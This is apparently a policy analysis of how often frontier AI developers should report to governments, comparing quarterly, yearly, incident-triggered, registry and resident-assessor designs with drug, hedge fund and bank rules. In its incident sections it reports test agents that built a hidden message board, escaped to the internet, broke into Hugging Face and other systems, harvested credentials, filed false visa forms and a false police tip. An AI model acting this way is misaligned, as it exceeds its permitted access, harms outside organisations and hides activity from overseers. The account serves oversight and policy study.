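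Together these requests come to about $3.2 million in the first year, before the manager's salary. At $150 an hour, the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours would cost all the reporting companies together $750,000. The two schemes differ, and much of California's money is for enforcement and whistleblower reports. But even the $618,000 for receiving reports is close to the $750,000 that the whole industry would spend writing them under the federal estimate. Counting only the developers' costs could therefore miss half of the total cost or more.

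Two people should have enough time to read the summaries. If ten large developers each sent four a year, and the two staff spent half their working hours on them, they would have about 45 hours between them for each summary. Hiring people with the right expertise is a bigger problem. The request works out at $309,000 per position, including any money for systems and overheads. The Future Society found that in 2023 Anthropic was advertising a salary of up to about €425,000 a year for a specialist in testing models for cyberattack skills. California could not have matched the top of that range even if it had spent the full $309,000 on pay.

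New York will pass its costs on to developers through a fee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill did not include the fee and that California has no equivalent. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000, ten times the official estimate for a year of federal reports. The fee could easily become the most expensive part of complying.

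The fee makes it more likely that the office will have enough staff to read the reports. It also gives developers a reason to complain if the office grows without achieving much. But it moves a cost from taxpayers to companies without making the system cheaper, and an analyst who counted both the fee and the office's budget would be counting the same money twice.

### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

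Frontier developers sell software that can read rules, analyse data and write documents, so they should be better at automating paperwork than almost anyone. Much of a quarterly report consists of facts they already store on computers, such as test scores and the compute used in training. A model could collect these, mark what had changed since the last report and adapt the text for each state. AEI's experiment offers some support for this, since Grok could already divide the Commerce Department's proposal into tasks and match them to sections of the rule in early 2025.

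In the same experiment, three models' answers to one question ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, so a company that relied on the wrong model could have planned for a quarter of the work needed or four times as much. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence of their abilities today. A developer's record of the hours it spent on similar reports before and after automating them would be better evidence.

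Automation would also leave some of the burden in place. Suppose that 233 of the official 333 hours go to collecting data and drafting, and 100 to legal review and approval by managers. If AI cut the time for data collection and drafting by 90%, the developer would still need about 123 hours, 63% less than before. A manager whose company can be fined for a misleading statement will probably want to read the report even if AI drafted it. Faster drafting would not reduce New York's fee or the harm from a leak.

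Frontier developers face a further difficulty if the model that drafts a report is also its subject. A developer that suspected the model of deception could hardly rely on it to summarise the evidence, and would need a person or a different model to check the summary.

If AI makes reports easier to write, governments could end up spending more on reading them. A developer that can produce 200 pages as easily as 20 may send all 200, and officials may ask for more because the extra pages seem to take no effort. Officials could also use AI to read the reports, but they would need a system secure enough for confidential filings and staff who could tell when its summary had missed something important.

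## What regular reports reveal and what they miss

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents up to the end of September involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's stray visa applications have the clearest dates, so they give a rough indication of when a government would have learned of such events from quarterly, yearly or incident reports.

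### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened after the company began training several research models in May and June 2026 that it did not intend to release. Agents are copies of a model that work through tasks autonomously, and OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and mostly offline. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in a shared software store, and the agents gradually turned the store into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board.

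By 4 July the agents had overloaded the store and put it out of service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted its tests of hacking skill. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. Many were stuck, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July one broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Over the next few days agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

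Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. Its staff found the agents after a security alert on 19 July and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The company announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

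*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. One possible reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the breach hurt nobody. Anthropic's McCandlish instead blamed the law's compute threshold. The breach arguably should have counted under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers. The agents got around controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in the law's sense.

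The state then sought information by other means. It had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, according to *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November it sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards and monitoring had let the agents reach outside systems (*California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*, News Made Clear, 2026). OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

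### The visa applications

The Anthropic case was much less serious. A model being tested submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, a department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of its systems.

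The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as getting around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic wrote that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. In a related case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The "minimal" impact may have depended partly on luck, because a false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

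The State Department learned of the May application after more than four months and of the August applications after five to ten weeks. The White House's reporting mandate followed a day later. Whether Anthropic was slow depends on when its staff discovered the applications.

### When each report would have arrived

The table is inferred from these dates rather than observed. It assumes that quarterly reports are due on the last day of each quarter, yearly reports on 31 December, and incident reports within 15 days of discovery, as in California.

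| Report | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, on catastrophic risk from internal use (California's question) | Early signs on 30 June, but only if OpenAI had assessed them; the breach on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI announced it | Probably never, since a stray visa form poses no catastrophic risk |
| Quarterly, on any unauthorised action by a model | Early signs on 30 June; the breach on 30 September | 30 June for May and 30 September for August, if Anthropic had discovered them by then |
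| Incident report under SB 53 | No duty to report, according to state officials | Almost certainly no duty to report |
| Incident report that includes near misses | Early signs by mid-June, if staff had recognised them as reportable; the breach by 4 August | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Yearly, on any unauthorised action | 31 December, five months after the announcement | 31 December, twelve weeks after Anthropic told the State Department |

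A legal deadline would have made little difference once OpenAI understood what had happened, because the company announced its involvement two days after the alert. Officials could have gained much more from hearing about the early signs in May, a month before the breach, and a duty to report near misses might have brought them that news. But such a duty would have relied on the team that saw the activity to recognise its importance and tell the right people, and OpenAI's own process failed at that step.

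A quarterly question about unauthorised actions would have been more likely to get around this failure. To answer it by 30 June, someone at OpenAI would have had to ask every team whether a model had reached the internet or contacted other agents without permission. The team that noticed the activity in May could then have mentioned it. Officials would have had only nine days to react before the agents first broke into another company's system, and that is probably too little time for a small state office. The managers who signed the report might have acted sooner, for example by keeping the tests on hold after the outage.

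This is the best argument from the events of 2026 for a fixed date, but it depends on their timing. If everything had happened a month later, the agents would have first reached the internet on 26 June. OpenAI might well have finished its report by then, and the next report would have come after the breach.

The argument also depends on what developers must report. Under California's wording, a developer that had not connected a few odd events to catastrophic risk would have no assessment of them to summarise. It could also argue that testing a research model does not count as using it.

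The State Department needed to know quickly which 20 visa applications were fake. Other officials mainly needed to know how often models do this kind of thing, and a quarterly or even yearly total would have been enough. Twenty separate incident reports about forms that nobody processed would be hard to justify.

### Why incident reporting missed these cases

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, argues that existing incident-reporting rules don't reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that other developers learn from them. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports in 2026, but the brief points out that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their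 agents had breached.

GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Both cases above happened during testing and injured nobody, so a rule that required reports only after an injury would exclude them.

Near misses could be numerous, however. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If lesser near misses were 100 times as common, the same review would have led to 300 reports. A developer could report the serious ones at once and send the minor ones in a single quarterly list. Including near misses could therefore make regular reports more useful instead of replacing them.

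The brief also recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but only because OpenAI agreed. GovAI says such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

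Two of the proposals would help investigators by requiring developers to preserve specified data and by providing more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had not noticed the activity on its own network, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to learn whose agents had attacked it.

Anthropic's review is good evidence that sharing lessons is valuable. The company began the review in response to the OpenAI incident, and the earliest of the three break-ins it found dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. If OpenAI had told only a confidential government office, Anthropic might not have looked. This is a reason to publish at least part of an incident report, or to have the office warn other developers.

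GovAI also suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. The subpoena and lawsuit that followed the Hugging Face breach show why a developer might hesitate to be candid. But broad protection could let a careless company escape liability by reporting promptly. A narrower version could bar officials from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources.

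Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures behind an incident, and officials would check that they had fixed them. That requires at least one later report on an agreed date. In its account, OpenAI promised many improvements, including more isolated test environments and clearer rules on who can stop a test. The public has no regular way to find out whether the company has finished them.

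### California's first year of summaries

If five to ten companies counted as large developers and followed SB 53's default schedule, they would have sent California's Office of Emergency Services between 15 and 30 summaries in the first nine months of 2026. The office's page on the reports does not show how many summaries developers actually sent, who read them, whether anyone asked a follow-up question or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

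The summaries are confidential and the office's yearly reports need only cover incidents, so the public could know no more about the summaries after five years than it does now.

This makes it hard to judge the only American quarterly reports now in force. If the office never visibly acts on a summary, critics and supporters can each choose the explanation that suits them. The summaries may have contained nothing alarming, or they may have contained a clear warning that the staff did not understand. The office may also have raised a concern privately, and the developer may have fixed the problem.

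The Hugging Face case is also inconclusive. A summary that OpenAI sent around the end of June could have mentioned the early signs, but only the company and the state government can check whether it did. California's subpoena suggests that the state lacked information it wanted. This is weak evidence against the summaries, though, because the officials who issued the subpoena may never have seen them.

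Cal OES could remove some of this uncertainty with little effort by publishing how many summaries it received, how many led to questions and how many led a developer to change its practices. With at least five companies filing, the totals would reveal very little about any one of them.

### Changes too gradual to count as incidents

Some important changes have no obvious point at which an incident report would be due. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often models in one training run communicated without permission or probed the systems around them, and found that both rates had risen during the run. The company also found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

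If developers reported these rates regularly, officials could see whether each generation of models behaved better or worse than the last, provided the method of measurement stayed the same. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to make its monitoring software catch more of this behaviour, so a higher rate in a later report might only mean that the software had improved. Quarterly figures would be less useful for following a single training run, which may start and finish between two reports.

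The growing use of AI to do AI research is another gradual change. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the US government a closer view (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Governments have reason to care because automated research could speed up AI progress and leave people checking less of the work.

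Suppose that AI runs 5% of a developer's experiments without human review in January, and that this share grows by 60% each quarter. It would reach 8% in April, 13% in July, 20% in October and 33% the next January, without any accident to report. An official with quarterly figures could see the pattern by July and predict that the share would pass 50% the following April. An official with yearly figures would not see the rise from 5% to 33% until January, only three months before the share passed 50%.

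The number would mean little without a common definition. One company might count an experiment as reviewed if a person glanced at the results, while another might count it only if a person had approved the design. The figures would also interest competitors because they would show how efficiently each company does its research.

Officials can ask for such figures without a regular report, but a company may not answer. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the company had not addressed a question about how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had told any government body. A compulsory request might have produced the number once, but to see whether it was rising, officials would have to ask again at intervals, which amounts to a periodic report.

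Anthropic could probably supply such figures without much trouble. It already publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy.

### The accuracy of developers' own reports

The events of 2026 also provide some evidence on how far officials can rely on what developers report. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July dated back as far as April, so a report filed on 30 June could honestly have stated that the company knew of none. A penalty for lying would not prevent that kind of omission. A duty to search test records before each report might, but searching more than 141,000 runs every quarter would take far more work than writing a summary.

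Reports can also identify a problem but understate its severity. In September, Anthropic reassessed the models' behaviour in these incidents and found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Readers of the system cards would have known about the faults but might not have expected anything so serious.

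First accounts of an incident are often incomplete. On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement in the incident, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. The more troubling August account described how some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. Most already had the correct answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the test required more.

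A report due within 72 hours would have contained roughly what OpenAI knew on 21 July. That would have been enough to warn other potential victims, but not to explain why the models behaved as they did. Officials would need a second report some weeks later, which could be a quarterly report if developers had to include updates on earlier incidents.

To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic published these corrections themselves, but this evidence leaves out any misleading report that a developer never corrected. Outside scrutiny has revealed at least one further case. In September, Reuters, citing published research and two sources, reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report and said such reports were "not just a tick-box", according to Reuters'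 *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public can't tell whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay.

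## Reporting schedules that change with risk

Few regulators in older industries make every company report equally often. They tend to ask for more frequent reports on whatever is new or large, and immediate reports of anything urgent. Economists have also studied how reporting duties change the behaviour of banks and listed companies, and some of their findings are discouraging.

### Medicines

The American rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), requires the maker of a new medicine to report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year. The company must report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of hearing about it.

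This schedule suits the way side effects appear. Suppose a company tests a medicine on 3,000 people, and the medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that nobody in the trials suffers it is 74%. If 300,000 people take the medicine in its first year on sale, about 30 of them will. The company therefore learns a lot in the early years and less later. The FDA can extend the period of quarterly reporting or bring it back, for example after it approves a major change to the medicine.

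Each periodic report must also analyse the 15-day alerts filed since the previous periodic report and list what the company has done about side effects, such as changing the drug's label. If AI developers had a similar duty, officials would be able to see whether OpenAI had made the improvements it promised after the Hugging Face breach.

The FDA's definition of "unexpected" could also help. A side effect is unexpected if it isn't on the label, or if it is more severe or more specific than the label indicates. Under a similar rule, describing the milder faults in its system cards would not have excused Anthropic from sending an alert about the more serious form.

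The three-year period would not suit AI because most models would be out of date before they qualified for yearly reports. The FDA's quarterly schedule also starts at approval, but a developer may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

A good safety record is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a medicine. If 300,000 patients take a medicine and none has liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 100,000. But millions of people can use a model harmlessly for a year without revealing much about what one skilled attacker could do with it.

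The EU exempts most generic medicines, which are copies of established ones, from periodic safety reports. Regulators can still request a report if they have a concern, and companies must report serious side effects. The nearest equivalent in AI is an unmodified copy of a downloadable model run by a second company. A report from that company would add little to what officials already knew about the model. But the comparison fails once the company trains the copy further, because even a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. It also fails for two separately trained models with the same test scores, since they may behave quite differently outside the tests.

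### Hedge funds

Firms that manage at least $150 million in private funds in the United States must report confidentially on Form PF, which helps officials watch for risks to the financial system. Most file once a year, but those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter. These larger firms must also report certain signs of stress, such as an extraordinary loss, as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

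In April 2026, two American financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed reducing these duties. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the minimum for filing at all to $1 billion and the threshold for quarterly reports to $10 billion. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026), the second change would release almost two-thirds of the large hedge fund firms from quarterly reporting, but officials would still receive quarterly data on more than 80% of the hedge fund assets that firms report. The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that the released firms would file once a year and no longer have to report signs of stress.

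This is an attractive trade-off, and critics of quarterly AI reports could reasonably ask for something similar. It works for hedge funds because a fund's size is a fairly good guide to the damage it could do. If a $50 billion fund has to sell everything quickly, prices fall across the market, but a $50 million fund doing the same has hardly any effect. AI regulators have no comparable measure of risk. They could easily find the developers with 80% of the computing power or 80% of the users, but those developers might account for much less than 80% of the risk of a biological attack.

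The proposal would also have SEC staff review the thresholds about every five years. That may be often enough to keep up with inflation, but the training compute of notable AI models would grow nearly 1,500-fold in five years if it continued at its recent pace.

Form PF also provides evidence that event-triggered reports can be useless. Private equity firms, which buy and run whole companies, have had to report events such as investors removing a fund's managers. Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts that after more than two years of these reports, the SEC found that they mostly reflected the circumstances of individual firms and did not necessarily indicate wider harm. The SEC proposed to abolish them. An AI regulator could also review the reports it receives to check whether they are useful, which is how the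 SEC reached this conclusion.

The older rules still apply. On 31 August 2026 the two agencies postponed a more detailed version of the form until July 2027 while they considered comments on the proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026).

### Banks that report too much

American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report whenever they suspect money laundering. A bank can face a large fine for missing a case but none for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), published in a law and economics journal in 2011, shows mathematically how these incentives can go wrong.

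In the model, a bank checks a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. With no fines, the bank doesn't check. With moderate fines, it checks and reports the transactions that look suspicious. With very high fines, it protects itself by reporting everything, which makes the reports worthless.

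Suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, one report in 12 concerns real laundering. If it reports every transaction, the figure falls to one in 100, the same rate investigators would get by choosing transactions at random.

Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year in the late 1990s, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the figures cover one country for less than a decade with no comparison group. Investigators may, for instance, have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

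Later research is divided. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) examined countries that had begun letting banks judge which transactions were risky. In most of them, the number of reports rose and the quality of the information fell, but the Netherlands was an exception. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2023) concluded that Italian banks were probably over-reporting under a similar system.

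But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after official inspections, using other banks as a control group. Inspected banks filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. Pressure to report therefore doesn't always dilute the information. Inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine only punishes the bank for what it failed to report.

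Flooding is less likely in frontier AI than in banking. There are perhaps ten large developers, so an official can call one and ask what a report means, whereas the banks in the model can't explain their suspicions in any detail. Developers also report on themselves rather than on their customers, as banks do. This gives them reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and lawsuits, and a fine for not reporting may only offset those reasons.

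The danger of over-reporting is greatest for near misses, which AI agents could produce by the thousand. If a government attached heavy fines to a vague duty to report "incidents", developers might well report every odd thing their agents did. Takáts suggested lower fines and a small fee for each report. A fee would be a bad idea for AI because officials still hear too little from developers. Putting minor incidents in a quarterly list would achieve much the same result by keeping them apart from urgent alerts.

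### Company accounts and short-term decisions

American listed companies have had to publish results every quarter since 1970. Critics say this makes managers neglect investments that take years to pay off. If AI reports had the same effect, a developer might put off a long safety project because it would produce no results by the next filing date.

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studied American companies from 1950 to 1970, when they moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Stock exchanges and the SEC imposed the changes at different times, so the researchers could compare companies that had just started reporting more often with companies whose schedule had stayed the same. Companies that reported more often reduced their investment in fixed assets, such as factories, by an amount equal to 1.5% to 1.9%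 of their total assets, and the fall lasted for at least five years.

The companies' productivity and sales growth declined, whereas productivity should have risen if they had simply stopped wasting money. The fall in investment was also concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, as would be expected if short-term thinking caused it.

The British experience was different. From 2007, UK companies had to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports, but it could describe events in general terms without giving sales or earnings. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that had to start publishing these statements with companies that already reported quarterly by choice, and found virtually no effect on investment. The rule ended in 2014, but by October 2016 only 9% of the companies had gone back to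 reporting less often.

The two studies are compatible if the content of the reports matters more than their frequency. A quarterly profit figure can embarrass a manager who has just built a factory, but a general description probably can't. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes a laboratory experiment in which frequent reports made managers' decisions modestly more short-term. The reports did not reduce overinvestment, though some people expect them to.

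The American debate has reopened, with the SEC proposing in May 2026 to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that many companies that switch will keep releasing important figures every quarter, at least at first. Investment bodies objected that the change would widen the gaps in what investors know, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026).

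This research gives little support to the idea that confidential AI reports would cause short-term thinking. The theory depends on managers worrying that investors will see a bad quarter and sell their shares, but investors never see the summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The worry applies more to public documents such as system cards, which customers and journalists read.

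A more relevant warning from the British study is that, among companies that already reported quarterly by choice, the share that gave both sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010. Nallareddy and colleagues thought these companies might have taken the regulator's loose requirements as a sign that less detail was acceptable. They had no control group for this result, and the financial crisis fell in the middle of the period. Still, some AI developers publish much more than the law requires, and a law that requires only a quarterly summary with little detail could encourage them to publish less.

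### Reporting only what has changed

The simplest way to adapt a fixed schedule is to keep the dates but let a company with nothing new to report say so. The Commerce Department planned something similar in 2024, and the EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from some updates when nothing relevant has changed.

If confirming that nothing had changed took ten hours each quarter, a company with an unchanged model would spend 40 hours a year on reporting instead of the 333 in the official estimate. Officials would still get a signed statement every quarter, which is better evidence that nothing has changed than no report at all.

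Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. Comparing the current model with the last one fully reported would catch a series of small updates, but risk can also change while the model stays the same. A customer might connect a two-year-old model to new software that lets it work unsupervised for hours, or researchers might invent a test that reveals an ability nobody had noticed. A useful confirmation would therefore cover the model, how people use it and what new tests show, which might take more than ten hours.

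### Tiers and triggers

Under a tiered system, developers of the most capable models report most often. The Code of Practice has a simple version of this, requiring six-monthly updates only for a developer's most capable models. This tier compares a developer's models with each other, so an old model drops out when the developer releases a better one, even if the old model is just as dangerous as before and millions of people still use it. A tier based on whether a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, would still include the old model, but it would depend on capability tests, which are often unreliable.

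Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to test half-heartedly by starting every new frontier model in the top tier and making the developer show that the model belongs in a lower one. A developer that tested carelessly would then have more reports to write. The FDA's rule works roughly like this, because a new medicine starts on the quarterly schedule and leaves it only with time. An AI developer might move to yearly reports after four quarters without a material change, and officials could return it to quarterly reports if they saw a reason to.

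Under triggered reporting, the law lists certain events, such as the release of a new model or a test score above a set level, and the developer reports soon after one occurs instead of on fixed dates. Officials get fresh information, and a developer files nothing if none of these events occurs. IAPS, however, wanted ad hoc reports to supplement the quarterly schedule.

A trigger based on a test score only works if the developer runs the test. If a model gains a dangerous ability on 1 March, the developer next tests for it on 30 May, and the law allows 15 days to report it after discovery, the government could hear as late as 14 June, 105 days after the ability appeared. A law that relied on triggers might therefore still need fixed dates for testing.

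### A light registry

A registry requires less from developers than periodic reports do, but it covers every qualifying model. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers register frontier models with a national government before releasing them to the public. Twice a year, developers would confirm that each entry was still accurate or update it.

A registry entry would include the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, its functions, the results of any tests the developer had run, and the security measures protecting it. The developer already has most of this information. The registry would not set safety standards or require a licence. Developers could save work by grouping related models into families and keeping full details only for the most capable model in each important respect.

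McKernon and colleagues also suggested enforcing the duty by requiring companies that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. A developer that failed to register would then lose customers as well as risk a fine. This could help with foreign developers, who might ignore an American fine but would not want to lose American customers. It would be less effective against people who download a model and run it privately.

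The proposal draws on registries for medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials. The EU, for example, requires companies to register any chemical substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The comparison is fair for identification, since officials need to know who makes a product before they can regulate it. But a chemical's properties don't change, so its entry stays accurate for years, whereas a model's entry could be out of date within weeks of an update, and officials might not find out for six months.

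The more serious gap is internal use. Developers would register a model only before releasing it to the public, so the registry would omit models they kept for their own research, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Auditors and resident assessors

A government could also rely on outsiders to examine a company instead of relying on the company's own reports. The more familiar version is a yearly audit, which Illinois will require from 2028. An audit provides warning even later than a yearly report, because the auditor needs time to write up the findings.

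An audit is more useful for checking whether a developer's short filings were honest, though it is much more likely to catch repeated omissions than a single one. Suppose a developer made 1,000 changes to its models in a year and told the government that none of the unreported ones mattered. If the developer was wrong about one change, an auditor who examined 50 of the 1,000 at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. If the developer was wrong about 60, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

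Resident assessors work inside the company for long periods. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

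Unlike someone reading a written report, an assessor in the building can notice something on the day it happens and ask the people responsible about it. Assessors can also tell whether a developer's tests were any good, which officials find very hard to judge from a summary.

The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on authority. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and can demand documents by law, METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, which the company could withdraw. Neither announcement gives the assessors a role in informing the government. To replace reports with assessors, lawmakers would have to give the assessors a right to stay and a duty to warn officials about serious dangers.

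Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, either. OpenAI's own staff saw early signs of trouble but did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, and six outsiders at a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests would miss a great deal too.

Resident assessors are also expensive. If each cost $300,000 a year, a team of six would cost $1.8 million, which is 36 times the roughly $50,000 that the official estimate implies for a year of quarterly reports. That may be worth spending at a company with the most powerful models in the world, but it would be far out of proportion to the risk at a company with one old model.

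### How long a warning takes

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 February that its model has a dangerous capability, and reports it on the last day the law allows.

| Schedule | Government hears on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after discovery, if the trigger covers it | 16 February | 15 days |
| Quarterly, next due on 15 April | 15 April | 73 days |
| Half-yearly, next due on 15 July | 15 July | 164 days |
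| Yearly, next due on 15 January | 15 January of the next year | 348 days |

The trigger looks clearly better, but only if it covers the discovery. Lawmakers have to list the reportable events in advance, and California officials concluded that the state's list did not cover the Hugging Face breach. If a trigger is combined with a yearly report, anything the trigger misses is not reported until the yearly report. If the trigger missed a quarter of such discoveries, the average delay would be about 98 days, longer than under a quarterly schedule with no trigger. The combination would be faster on average only if the trigger missed less than about 17% of them.

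Combining the trigger with quarterly reports would cut the average to about 30 days, even if the trigger missed 25% of discoveries. A trigger and a fixed date therefore make up for each other's failures. Frequent fixed dates are more useful when lawmakers have less trust in their list of events that trigger a report.

The delay also depends on the date of the discovery. If the developer had made it on 14 April, the quarterly report would have reached the government the next day, two weeks before the 15-day deadline. If the developer had made it just after filing on 15 July, the government would have waited 92 days. The delay can be even longer if each report covers only the quarter that has just ended. The developer would then not report a discovery made on 1 July until 15 October, 106 days later.

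### Three developers compared

The designs differ most in how they treat unusual companies. Consider three invented developers:

- **A leader** releases four models a year and uses even stronger ones internally. This year it finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.
- **A firm with an ageing model** trained it two years ago with slightly more than 10^26 operations. It still has many customers but has stopped developing new models.
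- **A small biology lab** has revenue of $20 million and releases one model a year, trained on DNA with about 10^24 operations.

In the table, only developers above 10^26 operations have to report, with two exceptions. The tiered system also covers any model that passes a test for dangerous biological skills, as the lab's model does. The registry also covers biology models of any size, because it is cheap enough for the government to include them. "Longest delay" is the longest time a covered developer could legally take to report a dangerous capability after discovering it, assuming each report is current on the day it is due.

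| Design | Leader: filings a year | Ageing model: filings a year | Biology lab: filings a year | Longest delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92 days | The lab |
| Yearly report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 365 days | The lab; trends within the year |
| Quarterly, changes only | 4 | 4 short confirmations | 0 | 92 days | The lab; changes wrongly judged minor |
| Capability tiers, quarterly or yearly | 4 | 1 | 4 | 92 days in the top tier, 365 below it | Dangerous models that do badly in tests |
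| Triggered by a release or a dangerous test result | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 days, or no limit if the trigger doesn't cover it | The lab; gradual changes |
| Registry with half-yearly confirmation | 6 | 2 | 3 | 184 days, or no limit for unreleased models | Internal use |
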